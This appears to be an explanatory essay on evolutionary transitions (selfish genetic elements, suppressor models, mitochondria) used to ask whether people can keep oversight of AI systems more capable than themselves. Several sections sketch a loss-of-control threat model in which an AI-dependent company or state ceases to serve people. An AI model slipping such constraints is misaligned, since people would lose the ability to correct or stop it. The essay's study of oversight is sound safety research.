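# Can weaker components durably constrain a stronger whole? Evidence from evolution and its bearing on human oversight of AI

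## How parts become wholes, and two meanings of control

A transition in individuality is an evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new unit that reproduces and undergoes natural selection as a whole. Every human body is the product of several such transitions. Its chromosomes join genes whose distant ancestors probably copied themselves separately, its cells descend from a merger of two microbes, and its roughly ten trillion cells have ancestors that lived alone. Biologists study these transitions to explain how complex life arose. Some researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) study them because in each one simple units became parts of something far more capable than they were, and people who build AI systems more capable than themselves may come to be in a similar position.

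### The standard cases

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry shaped this subject with their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which listed eight transitions: the first compartments of self-copying molecules, chromosomes, the division of work between DNA and protein, the complex cell, sex, multicellular life, colonies, and human society with language. Two ideas linked the entries. The transitions changed how living things store and transmit information, and entities that once replicated on their own could afterwards replicate only within a larger unit. Language fits only the first idea. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts critics' objection that the list lacked theoretical unity. Much later work has kept the second idea and dropped the entries that don't fit it.

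That leaves four cases that *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* treats as uncontroversial. Free replicators formed the first protocell, a simple forerunner of the cell. Two kinds of microbe formed the eukaryotic cell, the large, complex type of cell found in animals, plants and fungi. Single cells formed multicellular bodies. Insects formed eusocial colonies, in which most members raise the young of a few.

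In 2000 the biologist David Queller sorted such cases by whether the partners are related. A fraternal transition joins close relatives, as when cells form a body. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, as when two microbes formed the complex cell. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, adds that similar units gain at first from size alone and divide up the work later, while dissimilar units bring different abilities from the start. The main check on conflict is kinship in fraternal transitions and fairness in reproduction in egalitarian ones, which means roughly that neither partner can multiply at the other's expense. People and AI systems are not kin, so any union of the two would be egalitarian. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers such a union feasible, but thinks it highly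 improbable that humans will ever fuse with one another into something like a beehive.

Plenty of close partnerships stop short. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, require two things of a completed transition: the parts can no longer reproduce except as members of the whole, and so little conflict remains among them that one can treat the whole as a single organism pursuing its own reproduction. Slime moulds fail on both counts. Their cells gather into a fruiting body when conditions turn harsh, but they can live singly for many generations, and cheats do well among them. Social aphids have little conflict, yet they can breed without their soldiers. In *Melipona* bees the dependence is there and the conflict persists. (West and colleagues also leave human societies out, while Szathmáry keeps them on his list.)

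### Why a part can gain while the whole loses

Natural selection can act on parts and wholes at the same time, and it may favour different traits at each level. Biologists call it defection when a part gains by its behaviour at the expense of the other parts or the whole. The term describes an effect on reproduction and implies no motive, so it can apply to genes.

A small calculation with two groups of ten shows the conflict. Each member leaves one offspring plus twice the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.5 if it cooperates.

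| | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per defector | All offspring | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 22 | 76% |
| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 13 | 14% |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.86 | 1.64 | 35 | 53% |

Within either group, a defector has half an offspring more than a cooperator, because both get the same benefit but only the cooperator gives up offspring to provide it. If one of the eight cooperators in Group A stops cooperating, its own offspring rise from 2.1 to 2.4, but each of the other nine members has fewer, and the group's total falls from 22 to 20.5.

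Cooperators nevertheless increase overall, because the group that has more of them grows faster. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators, and the average defector in one that is 32%. Under Hamilton's rule, the central result in the theory of social evolution, altruism spreads when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *r* is relatedness, *B* the benefit and *C* the cost. Here *r* is the difference between those two percentages, 0.36, and *B* is 2, so *rB* is 0.72 offspring, which exceeds the cost of 0.5. The increase depends on cooperators being unevenly distributed between the groups. If each group started with five cooperators, *r* would be zero and the cooperators' share would drop from 50% to 43% in one generation.

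The increase also does not last by itself. If the same two groups kept growing by these rules, the overall share of cooperators would reach about 58% in the third generation and fall below half by the sixth, as defectors became more common inside the larger group. For the increase to last, something has to keep sorting cooperators together or remove the defectors' advantage. *Williams’ Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* traces the general principle to a 1966 book by the biologist George C. Williams: adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine it.

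In a laboratory version that Rainey describes, two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, alike except that one glowed red and the other green, grew together in each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half of the wells and founded two new communities from each survivor, each with about a hundred cells. When they picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an even mix, both strains persisted, because selection among wells offset the green strain's advantage inside them. The demonstration is clean, but the case is rather favourable, since the experimenters stood outside the system and could read the trait they cared about directly from the colour.

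### What the parts lose

A whole would be fragile if it had to win this contest again in every generation. In the well-established cases, the contest among the parts has subsided. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls this de-Darwinization, meaning that the parts partly lose the features that let them evolve independently.

Body cells are Godfrey-Smith's main example. They still vary, divide and pass on their traits, so selection among them remains possible. But a body begins as one fertilised egg, and this bottleneck makes its cells nearly identical, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. In animals like us, only the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, can found another body, so any advantage a liver cell gains by outgrowing its neighbours ends when the animal dies. Godfrey-Smith treats the bottleneck, the separate germ line and the overall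 integration of parts as three marks of a whole that reproduces in its own right, and all three are matters of degree. Oaks separate germ line from body much less sharply than mammals do, and slime mould colonies assemble from many cells instead of growing from one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, reviewing the idea in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, pointed out that a cell's own qualities come to matter little, since a germ cell has better prospects than a liver cell because of its position in the body.

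Selection on the whole cannot explain how bottlenecks and germ lines first arose if the whole did not yet exist. *Design for an Individual* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and concludes that the changes must have come from selection on the parts themselves, even though these changes ended the parts' independence. On that account, short-term advantage to the parts was enough, and no step required them to benefit in the long run.

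A part can lose nearly all of its independence and still have its genetic interests served. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, observes that the cells of a body descended from one cell have the same evolutionary interests, apart from new mutations. A liver cell dies without leaving offspring of its own, but the germ line carries the same genes, and the body's reproduction spreads them.

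### Two questions in one word

Szathmáry writes that a transition succeeds only if the higher level somehow constrains evolution at the lower one. He means that the whole constrains its parts, and most of the biological literature is likewise about whether the parts, or the whole, can suppress parts that defect. Bourke's terms suit this question. He distinguishes potential conflict, where members of a group have different evolutionary interests, from actual conflict, where they act on them, and he defines conflict resolution as any process that, over evolutionary time, reduces the costs of actual conflict. He measures those costs in the group's productivity, so a whole that got more work out of its parts and gave them less in return could count as a success.

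With AI, the question is instead whether the parts can hold the whole to their interests. Upward constraint is the power that parts have over what the whole does. Representation means that the whole's behaviour still serves the parts' interests, whether or not the parts actively ensure this. The liver cell has representation but hardly any upward constraint. The same is true of the subjects of a kind king whom they cannot remove. They may live comfortably for a long time, but their position depends on whatever makes the king kind, and if that changes they have no other protection.

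Suppressing defectors and holding the whole to account are different things, and a group can do either without the other. A cult may have excellent internal discipline and serve its members badly, while a club in which every member has a veto may be unable to collect its dues. The two are still linked, because parts that want to constrain a stronger whole usually have to act together, and each may do better by siding with the whole instead. Enforcement among the parts, which many biologists think underlies much of the cooperation in nature, can therefore help the parts control the whole or help the whole control them.

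Two more terms in the question, "weaker" and "durably", need definitions. A part is weaker than the whole when the whole can achieve more of its aims, in more situations, than the part can, including when the two conflict. This definition doesn't depend on size, number or age. A constraint is durable when it keeps working as the constrained side changes in ways that might free it. In biology, that means it lasts over many generations while both sides evolve. For AI, it means the constraint survives successive improvements in the systems, which may arrive every few months.

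### When a whole counts as an agent

Holding a whole to anyone's interests makes sense only if the whole behaves coherently enough to be held to them. A honeybee colony does, but a school of fish hardly does. Speaking to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit drew this line using an idea of Dennett's. We can describe any system physically, particle by particle; by its design, in terms of what its components are for; or from the intentional stance, as something with beliefs and goals. Kulveit counts a system as an agent when the intentional description is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" predicts a good deal in six words, while a physical description of the same cat would be enormously long. A higher-level agent is a collective whose behaviour is best predicted by treating it as having goals of its own.

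Godfrey-Smith distrusts agent language in evolutionary biology because he thinks it mixes the metaphorical with the literal and tempts people to see plots and strategies behind every outcome. Dennett replied that the mixture does no harm, that no sharp line separates real agents from as-if ones, and that he had looked in Godfrey-Smith's book for cases of biologists misled by agent language and found none. Dennett's position is enough here, because a test based on prediction leaves open whether a colony or a company has anything like a mind. This test is also looser than the biologists' standard. West and colleagues would expect a group to behave as one reproducing individual only where conflict inside it has all but vanished. A state with many internal quarrels falls well short of that, yet one can often predict its foreign policy by treating it as an agent with goals. Higher-level agents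 therefore include more than the products of transitions in individuality.

Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents composed of other agents, and he thinks mathematics describes it poorly. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, describes how members' preferences combine into a collective decision or contract, but the result is not another agent. The theory also offers no easy way to express how the whole influences its members, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Models of markets and their traders include influence in both directions, but Kulveit finds the interactions they allow too simple.

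"Higher" in this scheme refers to composition, not strength. The upper level can take agency from its members, as a cult does, or give them more, as a well-functioning family does. Agency can also shift down to the members until the collective becomes very weak or falls apart. A stronger whole is one of several possible outcomes and has to be shown case by case.

The cult also shows a problem with representation. Kulveit notes that its members more or less approve of what they are doing, and their preferences nominally agree closely with the cult's. If serving people's interests meant only satisfying their present wishes, a whole could represent its parts perfectly by reshaping them until their preferences matched its own. Biologists avoid this problem because they can measure a gene's interests independently, by how many copies reach later generations. Nobody has an equally simple measure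 of a person's interests.

The question about AI is whether people can keep an upward constraint on systems more capable than they are, even as those systems improve. People now exercise this constraint through oversight, which is their ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. The stronger whole might be a single AI system, or a company or state that has moved most of its thinking onto AI. Kulveit worries about such companies and states. He argues that institutions treat people well partly because they depend on human brains, and he expects them to lose that reason as the brains become less useful. Unlike genes and cells, people can foresee the problem and design the systems with it in mind. But they lack the shared genes that protect a liver cell by making the body's success the cell's success too.

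## Genes in a genome: how a majority suppresses selfish genes

The genes in a genome are not relatives of one another, and *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) classes the genome as an egalitarian alliance. Kinship therefore cannot explain why thousands of genes cooperate to build one body, but a rule of inheritance explains part of it. Animals and plants carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, passes on one of the two. *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel’s law?* (Zanders, 2022) describes the choice as random, a pattern geneticists call Mendel's law of segregation.

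Biologists call meiosis fair because each of the two copies of a gene has the same 50% chance of reaching a given offspring. A gene that cannot improve those odds can leave more copies only by helping the body have more offspring, which helps the body's other genes just as much. In meiosis, Szathmáry's general condition for unrelated partners, fairness in reproduction, means exactly this equal chance.

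### How selfish elements break the rule

A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission in a way that harms the organism's other genes. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* groups the methods into three types: reducing the transmission of competitors, copying itself more than once per cell division, and moving preferentially towards the germ line.

Elements that use the first method often kill the sperm or spores that don't inherit them. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, a gene called *Segregation Distorter* disrupts the development of sperm that carry a rival version of its chromosome. In fission yeast, the *wtf* genes make both a poison and an antidote, and spores that don't inherit the antidote die. Biologists call elements that bias their own segregation meiotic drivers, though some act after meiosis. *wtf genes are prolific dual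 poison-antidote meiotic drivers* states that such elements can be passed to up to 100% of a carrier's offspring, instead of the fair 50%.

Transposons use the second method. They are DNA sequences that move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Most insertions do little harm, but some break a gene, and researchers have linked transposons to human diseases, including cancer and haemophilia.

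Sex allows selfish genes to spread. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) explains that an element in an asexual lineage cannot leave the lineage it harms, and lineages free of it grow faster. Mating between unrelated individuals carries the element into new lineages every generation, so it can spread through a population even while it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. Sharing a genome does not prevent conflict among genes, but most of them benefit from protecting the organism that carries them.

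Organisms mostly function as coherent, purposeful entities, even though some of their parts, such as selfish genetic elements and cancer cells, could gain at their expense and damage them from within. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) call this the paradox of the organism in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*. The paradox is sharpest for the sex ratio. Theories that assume each animal maximises its own reproduction have predicted the ratio of sons to daughters very successfully across many species, yet biologists keep finding genes that distort it.

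### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that a "parliament of genes" suppresses selfish elements. A selfish element lowers the reproductive success of most other genes in the body, so those genes all benefit from suppressing it. Because they vastly outnumber it, they will probably succeed. In a 1977 paper, Leigh called the genes that gain from a particular distortion a cabal and the rest of the genome the commonwealth.

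Whether a gene belongs to the cabal or the commonwealth depends on the trait. A fly's Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so every gene on it would gain if males had more sons, and those genes form a cabal on sex ratio. On a trait such as wing length, they would gain from the same value as the rest of the genome, so they belong to the commonwealth.

The metaphor needs care because genes don't deliberate or vote. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, recommend using the language of interests to generate hypotheses, then checking them with formal models. In literal terms, Leigh's argument is about suppressors, genes that switch off the effect of a selfish element. A suppressor arises by chance mutation and spreads only if it leaves more copies than the version it competes with, whether or not this benefits the genome as a whole.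 Being in the majority helps because more genes provide more places where such a mutation can occur.

### When a distorter spreads, and when a suppressor does

Leigh showed that selection could favour a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter. Several questions remained, including whether some distorters might do serious damage and still escape suppression. In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) built a series of models to find out.

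The model starts with a large, randomly mating population in which some trait has the value that maximises each individual's offspring. A mutation then creates a distorter, which shifts the trait by an amount *k*. A parent with one copy of the distorter passes it to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of one half, where *t* is the transmission gain, but every carrier loses a fraction *c* of its offspring. A larger shift *k* increases both *t* and *c*.

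The distorter spreads when *c* < *t*(1 − *c*). The left side is the offspring it loses because its carriers reproduce less, and the right side is the extra offspring that inherit it among those that remain. An equivalent condition is (1 + *t*)(1 − *c*) > 1, where the left side is the number of copies it passes on relative to a fair gene in a healthy body. If nothing suppresses it, a distorter that meets this condition spreads until every individual carries it.

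Now a suppressor arises elsewhere in the genome. It acts only where the distorter is present, switching it off completely but reducing the number of offspring its carrier has. Once every individual has the distorter, those without the suppressor have 1 − *c* offspring, and those with it have 1 minus the reduction caused by suppression. The suppressor therefore spreads when this reduction is smaller than *c*, regardless of the distorter's own gain, *t*.

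In one of Scott and West's examples, suppression reduces fitness by 0.15, while a distorter of strength *k* has a transmission gain of 0.87*k* and reduces fitness by 0.9*k*^1.5. With these values, each of three distorter strengths leads to a different outcome.

| | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.4 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission gain, *t* | 0.174 | 0.348 | 0.435 |
| Distortion cost, *c* | 0.080 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
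| *t*(1 − *c*) | 0.160 | 0.269 | 0.297 |
| Does the distorter spread? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does a suppressor then spread? | No | Yes | None needed |

At *k* = 0.2 the distorter spreads through the population and stays, because the suppressor reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.15 while preventing a loss of only 0.08. At 0.4 the distorter also spreads, but carriers of the suppressor then have 0.85 offspring for every 0.77 that others have, an advantage of about 10% per generation. The suppressor becomes advantageous when 0.9*k*^1.5 exceeds 0.15, which happens at *k* ≈ 0.30. Above about 0.47 the distorter harms its carriers too much to spread.

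When the suppressor spreads, it also removes the distorter. A silenced distorter has no transmission advantage, and because the suppressor acts only when the distorter is present, individuals without the distorter avoid the reproductive burden of suppression and have more offspring. If the suppressor is always switched on, the distorter is neutral and can linger without effect. Stronger distorters generally disappear sooner than weaker ones, which limits the damage they do.

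The rule caps the lasting harm from a distorter at the harm done by suppressing it. That is reassuring only if suppression does little harm, because a population that permanently loses 8% of its offspring, as in the first column, has a real problem. Scott and West argue that suppression actually does far less harm than in this example. They point to a fruit fly suppressor called *Nmy*, which destroys the RNA message of a sex-ratio distorter called *Dox* before the cell can make a protein from it. If suppression reduced fitness by 0.05 in the example, the boundary would drop to about 0.15 and the distorter at 0.2 would be suppressed too. But Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, notes that suppressors reduce fitness in a number of known drive systems.

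### Why weak distorters do not stay weak

Scott and West find that selection usually makes a distorter stronger, even though it could avoid suppression by staying below the boundary. A stronger mutant replaces the original version as long as its additional transmission outweighs the additional loss of offspring. This continues up to a target strength, at which the gain and loss from a further small increase would be equal.

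In another of their examples, suppression reduces fitness by 0.1, while a distorter of strength *k* gains *k* in transmission and reduces its carrier's fitness by *k*/2. Suppressors spread once *k* exceeds 0.2, and the target strength is 1. A distorter that begins at 0.1 is safe from suppression, but stronger versions replace it one after another until one exceeds 0.2. A suppressor then spreads and removes the whole series. A milder version would have lasted longer, but selection cannot preserve it for that reason, because stronger versions outcompete it first.

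This result depends on the shape of the curves. With the values in the table, the target strength is 0.301 and the boundary is 0.303, so a distorter that evolved by small steps would stop just before triggering its own suppression. Under Scott and West's general condition, suppression fails if it reduces fitness more than the distortion does at the target strength. They also assume that one suppressor works equally well against the original distorter and all its mutant descendants. If a mutation could both strengthen the distorter and let it escape the suppressor, the two would keep evolving against each other.

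### What the size of the cabal changes

So far a suppressor has been available as soon as selection favours it. In reality the genome must wait for the right mutation, and the distorter does its damage during the wait. Scott and West therefore let new distorters and suppressors arise again and again over evolutionary time. The cabal makes up a share θ of the genome's γ genes. Each cabal gene turns into a distorter with probability ρ_D per generation, and each commonwealth gene turns into the matching suppressor with probability ρ_S. If the cost is high enough for suppression to pay, the average distortion over time is approximately

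*k*θρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S).

The formula multiplies a distorter's strength by the fraction of time that a distorter goes unsuppressed. Scott and West's own illustration uses a million genes, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for each kind of mutation, and the cost curves of the second example, under which a distorter of strength 0.6 spreads, and so does its suppressor. With a cabal share of 0.04, a new distorter appears every 2.5 million generations and its suppressor follows about 104,000 generations later. The trait is distorted by 0.6 about 4% of the time, so the average distortion is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96 = 0.025. With a share of 0.5, each suppressor arrives just as the next distorter does, so the average distortion stays at 0.6 despite the majority's suppression.

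Genome size and the general mutation rate cancel out of the formula, because raising either one produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion. The ratio of ρ_D to ρ_S remains, and it matters as much as the cabal's share. If suppressors were ten times harder to produce than distorters, the average distortion for the 4% cabal would rise from 0.025 to 0.25.

Real cabals tend to be small. Scott and West estimate that the Y chromosome, which would favour more sons, makes up 0.1% of the genome in the fruit fly *D. melanogaster*. In human females, the X chromosomes and the mitochondrial genes, which pass only through mothers, would favour more daughters and together make up about 4%. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, plasmids (mobile rings of DNA) make up 3.6% on average, and they could favour making more of the substances that benefit neighbouring cells.

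The formula fails for large cabals because several distorters are often present at once and their interactions affect the average distortion. Scott and West simulated two extremes. A crude distorter is partly vulnerable to suppressors that evolved against other distorters, and it harms the body even when a stronger distorter masks its effect on the trait. A sophisticated distorter is vulnerable only to its own dedicated suppressor and causes less of this extra harm. As crude distorters accumulate, they interfere with one another and the average distortion falls below the formula's value, whereas sophisticated ones reinforce one another and raise the average above it, especially in larger genomes. Scott and West expect such increases to be rare, since mutation should produce sophisticated distorters less readily and small cabals seldom have two in circulation together. When they let the strength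 of each distorter evolve as well, the average moved back towards the formula's value.

### Which genes do the suppressing

Scott and West's model covers only selfish elements that gain by changing the organism's traits, a distinction also central to Patten and colleagues' classification. This leaves out important elements such as *Segregation Distorter*, which kills rival sperm without needing to change any trait of the fly, and transposons, which simply copy themselves. The majority of genes gain much less from suppressing plain meiotic drivers.

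Veller models a driver that enters a share (1 + δ)/2 of the eggs and sperm of carriers with one copy and harms only individuals with two copies, reducing their offspring by a fraction *s*. Without suppression, the driver settles at a frequency *p* = δ/*s*. Stopping the biased transmission does not make the carrier itself any fitter, so a suppressor on a different chromosome benefits only in later generations, when its copies share a body with the driver less often. A suppressor next to the driver's position, on a chromosome that lacks the driver, benefits more directly, because it stays permanently with the healthier, non-driving version.

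For δ = 0.05 and *s* = 0.1, the driver settles at a frequency of 50%. By Veller's approximations, the neighbouring suppressor then has an advantage of 2.5% per generation and the distant one 0.125%. If suppression reduced fitness by 0.2%, the distant suppressor would not spread, but the neighbouring one still would. Even when suppression doesn't reduce fitness, neighbouring genes can be the likelier source of suppression against weak drivers. In a genome without exchange between paired chromosomes, distant genes become the likelier source only when the number of chromosomes exceeds 1 + 1/(2δ), which is 11 for this driver but only 2 for one with δ = 0.5.

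Leigh's picture of a broad majority of genes suppressing drivers holds up well when the driver is strong. But most genes gain so little from suppressing a weak driver that even a slight fitness disadvantage prevents them from doing so, and fair inheritance may then depend on the few genes that the driver most directly displaces.

### How quickly suppression can arrive

The P element, a transposon in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, is a well-documented case of suppression in the wild. Geneticists noticed it in the 1970s because males that carried it had defective offspring with females that lacked it. Ågren, Davies and Foster report that American populations of the fly evolved a way to silence it with small RNA molecules in less than 40 years. The element has since crossed into a related species, *D. simulans*, and several strains of that species can apparently silence it already.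 This supports the broader idea that genomes evolve suppression quickly, but it does not test the arithmetic of cabals, because Scott and West's model excludes transposons.

Sex-ratio distorters do test it. In most species with a driving X chromosome, researchers have found suppressors both on the Y and on the autosomes, the chromosomes that don't determine sex. Natural populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, as the model predicts, and laboratory populations that received a driver evolved suppression of it. Suppression can also evolve far faster than it did against the P element. Scott and West cite work on another kind of sex-ratio distorter in which a suppressor went from rare to universal in as few as about five generations. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes how a driving X chromosome called *Paris* spread from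 southeast Africa over two decades, north to Egypt and out to the islands of the Indian Ocean, leaving populations with a large excess of females. Suppressors followed only years later and restored the normal sex ratio in one place after another.

Such cases are probably a biased sample. A completely suppressed driver has no visible effect, and researchers often discover it only when a cross between populations separates it from its suppressor. Weak drivers are also hard to detect. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025) observe in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* that researchers found the classic systems by accident and because their effects were large. Biologists are therefore least likely to have noticed the weak distorters that the model predicts a genome will tolerate.

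Transposons make up about half of the human genome, and Ågren and Clark give a range of 30–80% for many animals and plants. Most of this DNA does little, so its abundance doesn't show that the rest of the genome has failed to suppress transposons. Once a host has stopped a transposon from moving, the sequence can stay in place for millions of years before mutations wear it away, and the copies that last longest tend to sit where they disrupt nothing vital. The total therefore reflects a long history of copying, most of which did the genome only modest harm. Transposons may spread much further when the host can't control them. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost the ability to restrain one class of transposons, and its transposon-derived DNA now exceeds the entire genome of related species.

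Transposons also do not form a majority in Leigh's sense, however much of the genome they occupy, because a cabal consists of genes that gain from the same distortion. Each transposon gains from its own copying, which harms the rest of the genome, including other transposons. Drivers compete in a similar way. Edvalson and Larracuente describe a model of the *wtf* genes in which competition between drivers is enough to make them diverge, even without suppressors.

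### Drives that no suppressor has removed

The hardest case for the parliament of genes is SR, an X chromosome carried by some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* in the woodlands of western North America. SR destroys the sperm that carry a Y, so these males father only daughters. It carries a set of chromosomal rearrangements more than a million years old. SR makes up to about 30% of X chromosomes near the US–Mexico border, becomes rarer further north and is absent in Canada. This pattern has hardly changed in 80 years. Under the model, the rest of the genome should have evolved a suppressor of such a strong and harmful distorter long ago.

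Price and colleagues consider four explanations for the lack of a known suppressor of SR and give reasons to doubt each. Large surveys from the 1940s to the 2010s found no suppressor, so researchers are unlikely to have missed one. SR's harm seems large enough to matter, since it can bias the sex ratio in laboratory populations so badly that they die out. The species also seems able to evolve suppression, because a subspecies from around Bogotá has completely suppressed a younger driver called *Overdrive*. Finally, the right mutation has probably occurred, given the fly's huge populations, several generations a year and a million years in which it could have arisen.

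Price and colleagues suggest that SR has become too complex to suppress. Its rearrangements prevent most exchange of DNA with the ordinary X and keep more than 2,100 genes together. Over repeated rounds of suppression and escape, this block could have accumulated additions that each defeated one suppressor. The defeated suppressors, useless but still harmful to their carriers, would then have disappeared, so a new one would have to overcome all the defences at once. Scott and West expect distorters this sophisticated to be rare. The idea is speculative, and Price and colleagues themselves point out that defences against vanished suppressors should decay if they reduce fitness. Later crosses are consistent with past rounds of suppression but don't prove that they happened. Edvalson and Larracuente report that sons with an SR chromosome in an otherwise Bogotá genome are mostly sterile, possibly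 because that subspecies lacks a suppressor that evolved in the United States during an earlier round.

Like SR, the *t*-haplotype, a driver in mice, appears to be ancient and unsuppressed, and four other fruit fly species have driving X chromosomes with persistent geographical patterns. What keeps these drivers from taking over may be something other than suppression by other genes. A driver can stop spreading because it harms its carriers, even if the majority of genes cannot suppress it. SR males, for instance, produce fewer sperm and may do worse when females mate with several males.

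Researchers are now trying to design gene drives that spread as well as SR does. An engineered drive typically cuts the matching site on the paired chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by using the drive as a template, so a carrier with one copy becomes a carrier with two. Researchers hope to use such drives to make mosquitoes less able to carry malaria or dengue. Their main worry is resistance, which in some experiments appeared within a single generation. It often comes from a mutation in the target sequence that stops the drive from cutting it, and this kind of resistance does not depend on genes elsewhere in the genome. Ågren, Davies and Foster conclude that the best prospects are drives that somehow constrain such mutations, or that reduce the host's fitness less than enforcement would. In the model, these are also the two ways a selfish gene can escape suppression.

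### A majority of parts and the whole they build

Scott and West define the individual's interest as whatever the majority of its genes would gain from, which is why a cabal's share can never exceed one half. In their model, suppressing a minority of genes therefore amounts to keeping the whole in line with most of its parts. This is reasonable for a fly, because its body has no line of descent apart from its genes and so cannot gain by turning against all of them at once. Brains complicate this, because they let a body pursue goals that its genes did not specify. The genome is good evidence that many weak parts can stop a few of them from steering the whole, without foresight or coordination, when suppression does the many little harm and they have the same stake in the outcome. It is not an example of parts jointly restraining a whole that stands to gain at the expense of them all.

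Even within those limits, suppression comes only after a distorter has appeared. In the worked example with a cabal of 4%, the suppressor came about 104,000 generations after the distorter, which harmed every individual for most of that time. A population can survive such a delay if the damage is moderate. A strong driver on a sex chromosome allows much less time, since it can eliminate one sex and the population with it. Species in which the suppressor came too late are extinct, so suppression is probably less reliable than the genomes of living species suggest.

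## Mitochondria in the complex cell: a partner that lost most of its genes

Mitochondria are the compartments where most complex cells use oxygen to release energy from food. They descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, and they still carry their own small genome. The merger of the two microbes was an egalitarian transition, but unlike a genome, whose thousands of genes have much the same stake in the body, the complex cell began with two partners, one of which ended up with nearly all the genes.

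### Two microbes become one cell

The host was an archaeon, a simple single-celled organism from a different branch of life than bacteria, and its closest known living relatives are the Asgard archaea. The incoming partner belonged to the alphaproteobacteria, a group of bacteria. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) used a molecular clock, which converts differences between gene sequences into dates, to estimate when the two met. It concludes that the partnership had probably begun by about 2.2 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived between 1.8 and 1.67 billion years ago. Of the gene duplications dated in the host's lineage, 85% came before the merger. By then the host seems to have had an internal skeleton, a transport system between compartments, and a nucleus.

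In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for the closest microbial relatives of the core eukaryotic genes. About half of the statistical support went to Asgard archaea. They could trace only a small share to alphaproteobacteria, and most of it concerned energy conversion and assembling iron–sulphur clusters, tiny structures that many enzymes need. If both results hold, the partners were unequal from the start, because the bacterium joined a cell that already had most of its own machinery.

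The bacterium gave its host a much better way of extracting energy. Its descendants now live in nearly every complex cell on Earth, and a mature human egg alone contains around 200,000 copies of the mitochondrial genome, but none of these descendants can live outside a cell any more.

### Where the genes went

The ancestral bacterium probably had thousands of protein-coding genes. Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, infer that at least 69 remained in the mitochondria of the last common ancestor, and that over 99% of the original set has since moved to the nucleus or disappeared. Among living species, the number in mitochondria ranges from about 67 in one single-celled jakobid to two in *Chromera velia*, a single-celled organism that lives with corals, and most animals have 13 (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024, *Evolution and maintenance of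 mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*).

Mitochondria contain more than 1,000 different proteins, but their own DNA encodes only about 1% of them, according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*. Nuclear genes encode the rest, which the cell makes outside the mitochondrion and then imports. Some of the genes inherited from the original bacterium now have other functions. *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA* cites an estimate that about 800 human genes descend from alphaproteobacteria and that only about 200 of them serve the mitochondria.

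Pieces of mitochondrial DNA often end up in the nucleus. For a gene to work there, it has to acquire nuclear control sequences and, usually, a tag that directs its protein back to the mitochondrion. The cell then has two working copies and can lose either. *Selfish Mitonuclear Conflict* (Havird, Forsythe and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothesis about why the mitochondrial copy tends to be lost. A mitochondrial genome without the gene is shorter, so it may replicate faster and displace longer ones. If so, competition among mitochondrial genomes helped remove the genes they used to compete, including those for copying DNA. Working genes very rarely move from the nucleus to the mitochondrion.

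Biologists disagree about whether moving genes to the nucleus was beneficial. A cell has many mitochondrial genomes but usually one nucleus, so keeping a gene in the nucleus saves energy, and nuclear DNA often mutates more slowly. Butenko and colleagues reply that a lower mutation rate gives no immediate advantage to the individual in which the gene moves. They think a newly moved gene usually works slightly worse at first and spreads by chance in small populations whose mitochondria mutate quickly. On either account, the bacterium's lineage could lose its independence gene by gene without benefiting from any step.

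### Why a few genes stayed

One explanation is that many of the remaining genes encode strongly water-repelling membrane proteins. If the cell made these proteins outside the mitochondrion, it would have trouble importing them or might deliver them to the wrong membrane. Another explanation, called co-location for redox regulation, is that each mitochondrion has to adjust its own machinery for respiration, which depends on the transfer of electrons (redox). A gene inside a mitochondrion can respond to a shortage there, while a nuclear gene supplies hundreds of mitochondria at once.

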